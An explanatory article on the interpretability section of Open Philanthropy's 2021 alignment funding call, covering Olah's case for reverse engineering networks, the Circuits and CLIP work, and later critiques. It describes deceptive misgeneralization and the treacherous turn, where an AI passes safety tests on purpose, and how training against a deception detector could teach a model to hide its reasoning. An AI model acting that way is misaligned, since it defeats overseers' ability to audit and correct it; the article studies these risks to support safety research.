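# The interpretability section of Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on AI alignment

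## What was the 2021 call, and who wrote its interpretability section?

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder, invited proposals for projects on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still reliably try to do what the designers intended. One of the call's four research directions was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than rules a programmer wrote. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the document describing this direction. He asked for work towards turning trained networks back into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

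### The funder

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, to mark its shift from advising mainly one donor to advising many. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Their fortune is still its main source of money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, from September 2026.

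In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended more than $400 million in grants, most of it for global health. Its staff found most grants by searching and networking. Open calls for applications were a new approach that year. Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, then the two chief executives, wrote in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that they hoped these calls would turn up strong candidates the staff would otherwise have missed.

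### What the funder feared

Two staff members, Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, ran the call and wrote its account of the risks, warning that the organisation as a whole might not share their views. They thought it plausible that AI systems would do the vast majority of productive labour later this century. They worried that systems more capable than people might acquire objectives nobody wanted, then gain and keep power in pursuit of them, until humanity had lost most or all of its influence over the future. They also worried that companies and armies would have an incentive to deploy a powerful system with doubtful objectives if it were cheaper or quicker to build than one with objectives people could be sure of.

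One remedy is to train on human feedback, where people judge what the system does and training pushes it towards whatever they judge to be good. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* listed four ways in which this could go wrong. First, the behaviour may be too complex, or its consequences too slow to appear, for people to judge it properly. Second, a system with a detailed model of its judges may deceive them by acting in ways that look good but turn out badly. Third, even with excellent feedback, a system may behave well on everything that resembles its training data, but in an unfamiliar context keep its abilities and use them to pursue an objective nobody wanted. Bergal and Beckstead called this "competent misgeneralization". The fourth and most worrying case is "deceptive misgeneralization", in which the system behaves well throughout training because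 that makes its designers more likely to deploy it, and pursues its real objective afterwards.

The four research directions addressed these fears to different degrees. In the first, measuring and forecasting risks, the funder wanted experiments on concrete problems such as reward hacking, where a system scores well on the literal training objective by means its designers did not intend. The second, techniques for enhancing human feedback, dealt with behaviour too complex to judge. In the third, truthful and honest AI, the funder wanted models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, partly because an honest model could help people judge its behaviour.

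Interpretability was the direction that the funder explicitly linked to competent misgeneralization. The published wording is less clear about whether this included deceptive misgeneralization, but other evidence suggests it did. An earlier draft of the call describes deceptive misgeneralization as a special case of competent misgeneralization, and Olah raised it directly in his own text, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, the "treacherous turn".

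Interpretability differed slightly from the other directions. Bergal and Beckstead explained in a footnote that the call focused on approaches that supply human feedback throughout training. They mentioned that one might instead argue from a system's internals that its objectives will stay acceptable, even where people can no longer give more feedback. Interpretability research could help with either approach.

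### The terms, and an unfinished draft

Anyone could apply, with or without a university or company affiliation. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million for a project of up to two years and asked for a description of two to five pages. Applicants had to set out their planned steps, the outcome they hoped for, and how that outcome would help avoid the failures above or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems take away humanity's influence. Open Philanthropy suggested spending most of the space on the steps and the outcome, and said it would examine the explanation of impact critically. Someone who wanted to study neurons in an image classifier therefore had to explain how that work related to the loss of human control over the future.

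Grantees had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. The funder would not renew grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones. The organisers extended the original deadline of 10 January 2022 by a week. They planned to decide in two stages, with final decisions by late March.

The plan looked more modest two months before publication. The August 2021 draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* set a ceiling of $750,000, allowed project descriptions of almost ten pages, and gave a deadline of 1 December. The draft was also incomplete. The organisers had left themselves a note under truthful AI to add more reasons why the work would be good. The interpretability direction had a one-paragraph summary and a placeholder for the link to the full document.

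When the organisers asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, to comment on the draft, they could link to full documents for only two of the four directions. They said they were unlikely to add or drop a direction at that stage. The interpretability summary appeared unchanged in the final version, so Open Philanthropy had settled the outline of what it wanted at least two months before Olah's full text appeared. When a commenter asked about future calls, Open Philanthropy described the exercise as "an experiment for us" and did not yet know whether more would follow. In 2025 it issued a much larger call, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, with roughly $40 million to spend over five months.

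### A wheel, a car and some vocabulary

One small example illustrates most of the vocabulary in the interpretability text. Olah took it from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons.

A neuron is a single unit in a network. It receives numbers from the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a parameter (also called a weight), adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The number it passes on for a given input is its activation:

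activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the network also learns. Training gradually adjusts all these parameters until the network as a whole performs well. Nobody chooses them individually or assigns them meanings.

Some of them turn out to have a meaning anyway. One neuron in InceptionV1 activates strongly wherever the image contains a wheel. It feeds a neuron in the next layer that activates strongly for cars. Because the network applies the same neurons at every place in an image, the connection between the two is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah observed in *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted for him, that these weights must be positive only at the bottom of the grid, because cars have wheels at the bottom. The car neuron also draws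 on window detectors, whose weights are positive at the top.

As an invented example, suppose the car neuron has a weight of +2 for a wheel at the bottom, −1 for a wheel at the top and +1 for a window at the top, with a constant of −2. An ordinary photograph of a car has a wheel at the bottom and a window at the top. If each counts as 1, the total is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the neuron is active. If the photograph is turned upside down, the wheel is at the top and the window is at the bottom, where it has no weight. The total is then −1 − 2 = −3, so the activation is zero.

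"Wheel" and "car" are features, properties of the input that the network represents internally. The two detectors and the weights between them form a circuit, a set of features and connections that together carry out a computation. Here, the computation combines parts into a car. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding the algorithm its parameters carry out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program when only the machine code is available, not the readable source. The parameters correspond to the machine code and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it.

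The upside-down car also shows the difference between black-box and white-box methods. A black-box tester uses only inputs and outputs, for example by showing the network thousands of photographs and counting the right answers, and would find the weakness only by thinking to turn a photograph over. A white-box researcher, who works with the network's internals, can see that the wheel weights are positive only at the bottom and predict the failure without testing it. In a real network other neurons might still detect the upturned car, so the prediction would need checking. The hope behind the interpretability text is that something similar could work for dangerous behaviour in much larger models.

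### The Circuits articles

Olah's approach came from the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped to found. The series began in March 2020, when Olah and his co-authors on the opening article all worked at OpenAI. The group proposed to study a single network, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron and weight by weight, while most interpretability researchers looked for a simple explanation of a whole network.

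In that opening article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a property they called universality. They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Among other things, they generated images that maximised the neurons' activation, rotated pictures to see which neurons responded at each angle, and examined the weights between neurons. They admitted, however, that they had only anecdotes to support universality.

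Later articles each covered a particular family of neurons. One described high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, and so help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a feature, and it confused them at first. The result is modest, but it bears directly on the 2021 call because the purpose of the research was to find things that nobody knew to look for. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group rebuilt a learned algorithm by setting the weights by hand.

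Two obstacles were already clear. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues called these neurons a major challenge for the whole programme. The other obstacle was the size of the models. In an August 2021 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

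### Olah's authorship, and why it matters

Olah wrote the interpretability section, according to Bergal and Beckstead, under whose names it appeared on the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2021. In the post's opening note, they explained that they had not wanted to commit him to answering comments on it. Bergal's index to the series, posted under the username abergal (2021) as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, also lists only Bergal and Beckstead, the two organisers, for interpretability. For each of the other directions, it lists an additional contributor: Jacob Steinhardt for measuring risks, Ajeya Cotra for human feedback and Owain Evans for truthful AI.

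They did not mention his employer. Olah had led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020 and then left to help start Anthropic, as the interviewer explained in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Anthropic had announced itself publicly in May 2021, with $124 million of investment. In that announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed the team's earlier work on circuits and included tools for making large models more interpretable among its main aims.

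The person who described what outsiders should work on had largely created the approach himself, and he worked at a company that stood to gain if others extended it. He wrote that the funded research would most likely resemble Circuits, though the funder was open to other ideas. There was good reason to ask him, because hardly anyone else had read algorithms off a network's weights, and a generalist at a foundation could not have written so specific a list of problems. But the preference for Circuits was therefore the judgement of its leading practitioner, and applicants with a different idea of interpretability had reason to read it that way.

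Open Philanthropy and Anthropic also had personal and financial ties. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's May 2021 funding round. He also served for a time as a nonvoting observer on its board, according to the *New York Times* article quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Karnofsky, who oversaw the half of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking that included AI risk, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025.

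These ties matter mainly for the choice of research agenda, because a small circle of people who knew one another well decided what promising interpretability work looked like. They are not evidence that anyone shaped the call to benefit Anthropic, and a grant of at most $1 million would have meant little to a company that had just raised $124 million. Olah was frank about the approach's limits, calling scale its main weakness and telling prospective applicants that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

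## Why did the call ask for neural networks to be reverse engineered?

Olah wanted reverse engineering because he thought that testing a model's behaviour would always leave a gap. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted for him, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can test for the safety problems they foresee, and can probably train them away with human feedback.
2. Nobody tests for a problem that nobody has thought of. A model might also pass every test because it behaves well only during training.
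3. Software engineers face a similar difficulty, and they largely get round it by reading code and reasoning about it.
4. A network's parameters resemble a program's machine instructions, and researchers have already turned some of them back into readable algorithms.
5. If researchers could do this for whole networks, auditors might catch unforeseen faults in them, as engineers do in code.

### What testing misses

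Olah used "known problem" to mean one that people can easily anticipate before they deploy a model, or easily see in its behaviour. For example, if a chatbot insults its users, someone can check for insults and mark them down in training until they become rare. An unknown problem is one that people would not think to check for, so they would give no feedback on it. For example, a chatbot might give slightly worse medical advice to people who mentioned their children, and this could continue for years before anyone compared the answers.

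There are also problems that people foresee and train against without knowing whether the training worked. The extreme case is Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a plan to keep an AI system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. The flaw is that good behaviour inside the box helps a friendly and an unfriendly system alike, because both have reasons to want to get out. Bayes' rule shows why this would make testing useless:

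odds of unsafe after a pass = odds of unsafe before × P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)

Passing a safety test is normally evidence that a system is safe, because an unsafe system is less likely to pass. But if an unsafe system can recognise the test and pass on purpose, safe and unsafe systems are both almost certain to pass, so even repeated passes provide little evidence of safety.

To pass every test by deception, a system must have an objective of its own, be able to tell when people are testing it, and never make a mistake, since a less skilled deceiver would fail some tests. The more ordinary worry, that people won't think of everything they should test for, needs none of these assumptions and applies to any model.

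### Weights as machine code

Olah's comparison of parameters to machine code appeared before the call, in *Visualizing Weights*, a Circuits article from February 2021.

In one special case, a neural network can literally be reverse engineered. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* trained another model to translate such weights back into the program, and it worked reasonably well. But those weights had been compiled from a program to begin with, unlike the weights of an ordinary trained network.

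In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described how software engineers write down some goals or a design document, then write source code, and then compile it. A reviewer can check each stage against the one before. Engineers also write source code for colleagues to read, with named variables and comments. The designers of an ordinary neural network instead choose a measure of performance, and training finds numbers that score well on it, whether or not those numbers implement a tidy algorithm.

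The lack of a specification is arguably a bigger problem than the lack of source code. A bug is a difference between what a program does and what it is supposed to do. Systematic verification, one of the methods Olah mentioned, means proving that code meets a stated requirement. An auditor who had perfectly recovered a network's algorithm would still have to decide which parts were faults, and nobody would have written down a requirement that covered an unforeseen problem.

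Good reviewers often recognise a bad idea on sight, so this isn't fatal. For example, anyone can see that a car detector might miss an upturned car if it looks for wheels only at the bottom, even without a written rule about upturned cars. But finding such flaws then depends more on the auditor's judgement, and less on the code being readable, than the analogy suggests.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Olah used a comparison closer to the real situation. He imagined that people in 2012 had found a compiled program on the internet that could do things nobody knew how to program, and said everybody would have rushed to reverse engineer it. That is harder than reviewing a colleague's code. People who reverse engineer ordinary software try to translate as few instructions as they can, which is easier when they know what they want to find out, but an auditor looking for something nobody anticipated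 has little idea which instructions to skip.

### The evidence from CLIP

Olah pointed to an analysis of CLIP to show that reading a network can reveal unanticipated problems. CLIP is an OpenAI model with a vision side and a language side. OpenAI trained it on images and captions from the internet to give a high score to an image and text that match.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the vision side of CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. Using much the same methods as the Circuits articles, they could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer. They identified neurons for gender, age, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parental status. Neurons for regions of the world also responded to ethnicity.

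They then traced what some of these neurons did. Leaving out a scaling factor and the positions of things in the image, CLIP's score is approximately

score ≈ xᵀWt

where x is the list of neuron activations for the image, t is the list of numbers that represents the text, and W is a grid of weights. If the text stays fixed at "I feel pressured", then Wt gives one number for each image neuron, which says how far that neuron raises or lowers the score. For "pressured", a neuron for Asian culture raised it. For "accepted", an LGBT neuron did, and for "confident", one for being overweight.

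The formula is approximate, so Goh and colleagues checked it. For each emotion word they displayed, they took the neuron with the largest contribution, artificially raised its activation while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the word's score went up.

This is good evidence about a mechanism but weaker evidence of harm, because it comes from a blank image rather than a photograph of a person. Goh and colleagues warned that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. For example, a neuron that detects hate speech might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that refute them. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests several measures of social bias in CLIP's representations and reports that none consistently predicts bias in tasks built on CLIP, such as captioning.

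Bias was also a known problem in 2021. The original CLIP paper, Radford, Kim and colleagues' *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), included black-box tests for bias. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) described such tests in more detail in *Evaluating CLIP*. They gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces and a set of labels that included "gorilla", "animal", "thief" and "criminal". CLIP gave a non-human label to about 14% of the Black faces, and to fewer than 8% of the faces in every other group. It also gave crime-related labels to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60. When the researchers added "child" to the set, CLIP gave crime-related or non-human labels to far fewer young people.

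The white-box work found a related fault. OpenAI's own summary, *Multimodal neurons*, reports a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Here the two methods found much the same problem, and the black-box method also measured how often it affected the output.

Olah answered that bias researchers mostly looked at a few categories such as race and gender, so finding the others was a proof of concept. That is fair, but the result is modest, since anyone with a list of legally protected attributes could have tested for each. Goh and colleagues gave a better example in a side note, where they suggested that CLIP might treat parents differently when there is a child's drawing in the background. Few testers would think of that, but the idea comes easily after seeing a neuron that responds to children, toys, children's drawings and the word "mom". However, Goh and colleagues offered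 it only as a possibility and gave no test showing that it happens.

The same article contains apparently stronger support for Olah's argument, which he left out. Many CLIP neurons respond to written words as well as pictures. Looking through them by hand, the researchers noticed that a neuron for waste containers also responded to the word "trash". When they printed "trash" across ordinary photographs, CLIP classified 95% of them as waste containers, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. OpenAI believed that earlier systems did not have this weakness.

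Even so, it's hard to say how much the neurons helped the researchers find these attacks. They found others, such as "shark", by trying the names of image categories one after another. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read and proposed attacks of this kind.

An auditor who finds no neuron for deceiving people can't conclude that the network has no concept of deception. OpenAI staff noticed that CLIP could often tell whether a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but they searched for a San Francisco neuron and never found one. They suspected that the network stored the information in some more complicated form.

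### What supporters saw in it

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the whole call in *Alignment Newsletter #168* (2021), thought interpretability had the most obvious path to impact. He reasoned that if people knew what algorithm a network was running, they would have a much better chance of catching problems, especially when the network was deliberately working against them. He said it was one of the few areas where nearly everyone agreed that more progress would be especially valuable. He was also enthusiastic about the call's direction on measuring risks, but said that good measurements would not make him highly confident that a system was safe, because it might behave well until it could carry out a treacherous turn.

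Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, gave fuller reasons in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). His main fear was that a powerful AI system would deliberately do something destructive that nobody wanted. He doubted this would surprise people who had a reasonably complete account of how the network was thinking. They could see, for example, if the model was behaving well only because it was being watched. Even a partial account might settle some disputes about how models generalise. Christiano thought such a warning would be a start, but did not claim it would be enough for people to fix the problem.

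He also noticed that other people's plans for training safe AI often included interpretability. Some wanted to use it to find the situations in which a model would misbehave. Others wanted to use it to keep deceptive intent from developing, or to learn what a model knew so that they could judge its answers. He couldn't say which of these plans would work, but he took their shared need for interpretability as a sign that it was important.

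Some of the plans could make the method less reliable, though. Christiano warned that if developers train a model not to appear to have certain thoughts, it will end up hiding them. Suppose a tool flags deceptive reasoning and developers penalise every flag. Training can lower the penalty by removing the deception or by changing its internal form until the tool no longer recognises it. The flags would stop in either case, so developers couldn't tell from the tool which had happened. Christiano didn't know whether any technique would keep working under such training.

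Auditing a finished model, the use Olah had in mind, avoids the problem, but the problem returns if a company keeps retraining the model until it passes. Christiano thought models might eventually learn to hide their thinking even without such training, but he expected this to be very hard for them and expected careful observers to be able to see the attempt. Either way, he thought the early warning justified the research.

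### The case against the premise

By 2023 interpretability had become one of the most popular subjects for new safety researchers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, thought it had become too popular. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT model deceiving people, it would far more likely have found out by prompting the model than by examining its circuits.

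One of his objections, which he took from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, challenges the central part of Olah's case. A model that would seize power if it had the chance need not contain a plan to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for ending up in a jungle. It might work out what to do only when the chance arose, in which case an auditor who examined the network beforehand would find no plan. The tendency to seize power must still come from the parameters somehow, but it would be much harder to recognise than a plan.

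Segerie also denied that anyone could sort a network's features into safe and dangerous ones. A neuron that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a model must know about lies to recognise a fraud. Without a specification, an auditor can read a part correctly and still not know whether it is a fault. Segerie preferred to build systems that reason step by step in plain English, which people can monitor without examining the network's internals. Yet he granted that interpretability tools might help people find problems that test sets and deliberate attacks miss, which is most of what Olah had claimed for them.

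In a comment on Segerie's essay, Richard Ngo said it was a mistake to demand a list of uses from basic science, since nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what electricity was. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers had chosen interpretability. Abram Demski commented that much of the essay showed only that existing work was unimpressive, and that the answer was to do better work.

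Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, defended interpretability as a bet on new tools that other alignment methods could use, though he said it was very hard to predict what those tools would be. This was a looser justification than he had in 2021, when he saw an obvious path for interpretability to help. He also favoured trying interpretability on practical tasks, because researchers who misunderstand a model will visibly fail at them.

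Segerie later reviewed his claims and decided that calling auditing for deception "out of reach" had become slightly too strong. He also decided that he had underestimated how well researchers could extract features from large models. He still thought that auditing for deception was much simpler without interpretability, a judgement that later audits of models would test.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubted that the kind of explanation Olah wanted could exist. They were responding partly to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more interpretability research that spring. They argued that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule, and that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture a modern model, which fills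 terabytes. They also pointed to the field's poor record, including a case in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, only for those components to work less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Their point about compression is the most serious challenge to the 2021 argument. Short explanations leave out exceptions, and risks often lie in those exceptions. Auditors who read a simplified account of a network may therefore miss the unforeseen cases they were looking for.

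The comparison with code offers a partial answer, because no engineer holds a large program in their head. They look up the part they need. Ryan Greenblatt, in another reply to Segerie, estimated that a successful explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, which people would then query. He meant this to show how far the field was from success, but it also shows that a successful explanation need not be short. The philosophers Kästner and Crook are more hopeful in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Biologists discover how complex systems such as organisms work by coordinating many methods, and Kästner and Crook think AI researchers should do the same, because safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole.

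Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, through representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. Like reverse engineering, this uses the model's internals, but it doesn't require recovering an algorithm. However, researchers first have to choose the property. The method may therefore deal well with dangers that people can already name, but it leaves open how to find others.

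## What would have counted as understanding a network?

Understanding a neural network can mean having a good guess about a few neurons or being able to write out the whole network from scratch. Olah tried to be more exact in the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted for him. He set six conditions for research projects and suggested three ways to define a fully reverse-engineered network. His model case was a small circuit that detects curves.

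### The six conditions

1. Research should connect a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. This excludes work that never reaches the weights, such as a map of which pixels in a photograph affected the answer.
2. A rigorous account of a narrow part is better than a looser account of the whole. A complete explanation of ten neurons would beat a rough tour of every layer.
3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms that nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes. This excludes a detector that researchers train to find one property they have already named.
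4. Methods should work on standard, widely used networks. This excludes techniques that only work on specially built ones, such as the compiled transformers that Tracr produces.
5. Methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of a network. This excludes a technique that could only ever explain an image model's first layer.
6. Enough human effort should plausibly be able to finish the job, and the effort must not grow exponentially with the size of the model or the complexity of the computation.

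Suppose it takes an hour to explain one neuron. InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would take one person about five working years, and a network twice as large would take ten. Olah would accept this under the condition on effort, even though it is slow. But if a method had to examine every possible group of neurons, hiring more people would soon stop helping, because twenty neurons form about a million groups and forty form about a trillion.

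### Where the conditions conflict

It's hard to satisfy all six at once. Rigorous explanations are easiest in tiny networks that researchers train on a puzzle, but nobody uses those networks for anything else. But Olah said that a network designed to be interpretable would also count as a milestone if it performed as well as an ordinary one and was as easy to train.

The preference for narrow, rigorous work is also in tension with the demand for a path to full understanding. Someone can explain ten neurons perfectly and learn little about whether the same method would work on the other 9,990. Olah wanted both, and was particularly interested in proposals for scaling up. Paul Christiano put more emphasis on understanding small parts. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he argued that the field's real problem was that researchers almost never understood any part well, so it was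 too early to worry about methods that scale badly. If people learned to do the job properly by hand, he expected they could automate the steps efficiently enough for the largest models. He also feared that moving to large models too early would give a false impression of progress, because as models grow, their most interpretable parts get easier to understand while their least interpretable parts get harder.

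The call assumed that people can understand the algorithms inside a network, which is an exception to the ban on prior assumptions. Olah wrote that people who keep explaining features one at a time will eventually understand a whole network, but only if every feature is understandable to a person, and he admitted that a great deal depended on that condition.

### Three definitions of full understanding

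Olah's first definition borrows the idea of a proof by induction, in which each step relies on the one before. Researchers need a theory of what every neuron does. They then go through the network layer by layer, take their theories of the previous layer as given, and show that the weights produce the next layer's features. In symbols, let h(l, i) be the actual activation of neuron i in layer l, and let f(l, i) be the activation that the theory predicts. The proof has three parts:

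Start: f(0, i) = h(0, i), because layer 0 is just the input

Step: max(0, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(l−1, j) + bᵢ) ≈ f(l, i), for every neuron i in every layer l

Conclusion: h(l, i) ≈ f(l, i), for every neuron in the network

For the car neuron, researchers would assume that the earlier neurons detect wheels and windows, then show that the weights combine these into a car detector. Olah liked this definition partly because the same procedure could verify some kinds of safety claims.

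The "≈" hides a difficulty. Suppose the theory is wrong by at most ε at each step, and the absolute values of the weights coming into any neuron add up to at most L. Then the largest possible error in layer l is

e(l) ≤ L × e(l−1) + ε

If L is 2 and ε is 0.01, the error after ten layers could be as large as 10.23. In practice, errors often partly cancel, but a proof has to show that they do. The theory is also hard to state exactly when it involves a concept like "wheel", because nobody has a formula for it as they do for a curve.

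Under Olah's second definition, understanding a network means having a theory that explains every parameter. For example, the position of a car's wheels explains the weights between the wheel neuron and the car neuron. Such explanations are easy to invent after seeing the weights, so Olah said an ideal theory might predict parameters before anyone looked at them, or predict the effect of changing them. He admitted that even people who fully understand a circuit often can't predict the effect of a change.

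Under his third definition, researchers understand a network if they can reproduce it by writing the weights by hand from their theory alone. This is the most convincing demonstration, because no one can derive weights from a vague theory. But two programs can give the same answers using different algorithms, so a successful copy shows that the researchers know one algorithm for the task, which may not be the one the network uses. They would still need to compare the copy's internals with the original's.

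All three definitions also apply to parts of a network. Olah said that his group had roughly achieved all of them for curve circuits.

### The model case

InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons that respond to curves at different angles. In *Curve Detectors*, the Circuits group said it chose them partly because they are easy to study. Artificial curves are simple to generate, and a curve detector is a small step beyond the edge detectors that most researchers already accepted.

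The circuit behind these neurons has about 50,000 parameters. Its early layers detect edges, later ones combine the edges into lines and rough curves, and the last layer combines those into cleaner curves. Each curve neuron has positive weights for the pieces that lie along its arc. The neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one mostly explains the rest. Olah estimated that such symmetries can make early vision up to 50 times simpler to study.

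Olah wrote the replacement weights himself and at first avoided looking at the original network. The group then tested both versions on artificial curves. According to *Curve Circuits*, the handmade neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of angles and radii.

A preliminary experiment went further and put the handmade circuit inside InceptionV1. Christiano reported the results. When the researchers set the curve neurons' activations to zero, the network's accuracy fell by 3.3%. When they put in the handwritten version instead, they recovered about half of the loss. The calculation is

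share recovered = (A_replaced − A_zeroed) / (A_original − A_zeroed)

where A is accuracy. A useless replacement scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Here the top of the fraction was about 1.65 and the bottom was 3.3, which gives 0.5.

### Christiano's doubts about the experiment

Christiano thought this was the right kind of test. If researchers could replace part of a network without making it worse, he would find that more persuasive than any other evidence about how networks work. But he had reservations about the result.

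One was that the sample was small enough for the effect to be noise, though he doubted that all of it was. If a network that is right 70% of the time were tested on 1,000 images, the standard error of its measured accuracy would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the recovery in the curve experiment. Testing both versions on the same images would reduce the noise, but a real effect could still be much larger or smaller than the measured one.

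His other main doubt was about the comparison with zero. The rest of the network was trained with the curve neurons' normal activations, so fixing them at zero may disrupt it badly, perhaps more than removing the neurons and retraining the network would. In that case, a replacement could recover half of the loss by matching some crude statistics. For example, suppose that fixing each neuron at its average activation, whatever the image, recovered 45% of the loss. The handwritten algorithm's curve detection would then account for only 5 of the 50 percentage points. Researchers could check this by adding the average as another baseline.

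Christiano also suspected that curve detectors were among the easiest circuits to replace, and that a randomly chosen neuron would be much harder. He thought the group could have got a cleaner result with more work. For instance, its handmade circuit worked in greyscale, although the original network processed colour images. He recommended "finishing the job" on curves as a project for someone entering the field, and wanted a replacement that performed at least as well as the original.

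To make that easier, he would have let researchers replace a neuron with any efficient function, without having to write it as weights in the same architecture. He would also have let them study where their version went wrong and revise it, which conflicts with Olah's rule against consulting the original. Revision would probably produce better replacements, but it would make it harder to tell whether the researchers understood the algorithm or had just adjusted their version until it fitted. Christiano accepted that this would take a subtler judgement.

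The network turned out to have more curve detectors than the ten neurons Olah offered as a nearly finished example. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that need not line up with single neurons, and found several additional curve detectors that were invisible to anyone studying one neuron at a time. Olah's definitions can accommodate these detectors, because he allowed for theories about features in some form other than neurons.

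### How far there was to go

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 3.5 million times as many as the curve circuit. Even if researchers found symmetries throughout the network that made the work 50 times easier, they would still face the equivalent of 70,000 curve circuits.

Olah hoped that auditors might not need to read the whole model. As a fictional example of success, he imagined researchers discovering that 0.1% of a model was responsible for social reasoning, so any attempt to mislead people would turn up there. In GPT-3, that 0.1% would be 175 million parameters, as many as in 3,500 curve circuits.

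Olah described InceptionV1 as by far the closest thing to a fully reverse-engineered model, with about 30% of its neurons (around 3,000) understood. This figure does not mean that anyone could explain 30% of the network's behaviour, or that all 3,000 neurons had been studied as closely as the curve detectors. The curve circuit makes up only about 1% of the network, which has several million parameters. Researchers also began with the easier neurons, so the remaining 70% would probably take much more than twice the effort.

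### A network that adds

The best-known claim of full understanding since the call involves a much simpler task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The number after 112 is 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network, which has roughly 225,000 parameters, first memorised the 30% of possible sums used in training and much later learned to do the rest.

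Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as rotations. It turns each input into sines and cosines, combines them with the trigonometric identities that people learn at school, and gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

When c is the right answer, all five cosines equal 1 and the score is as high as possible. The five waves peak together only at this answer. One frequency k would not be enough. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's, but with k = 35 the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99.

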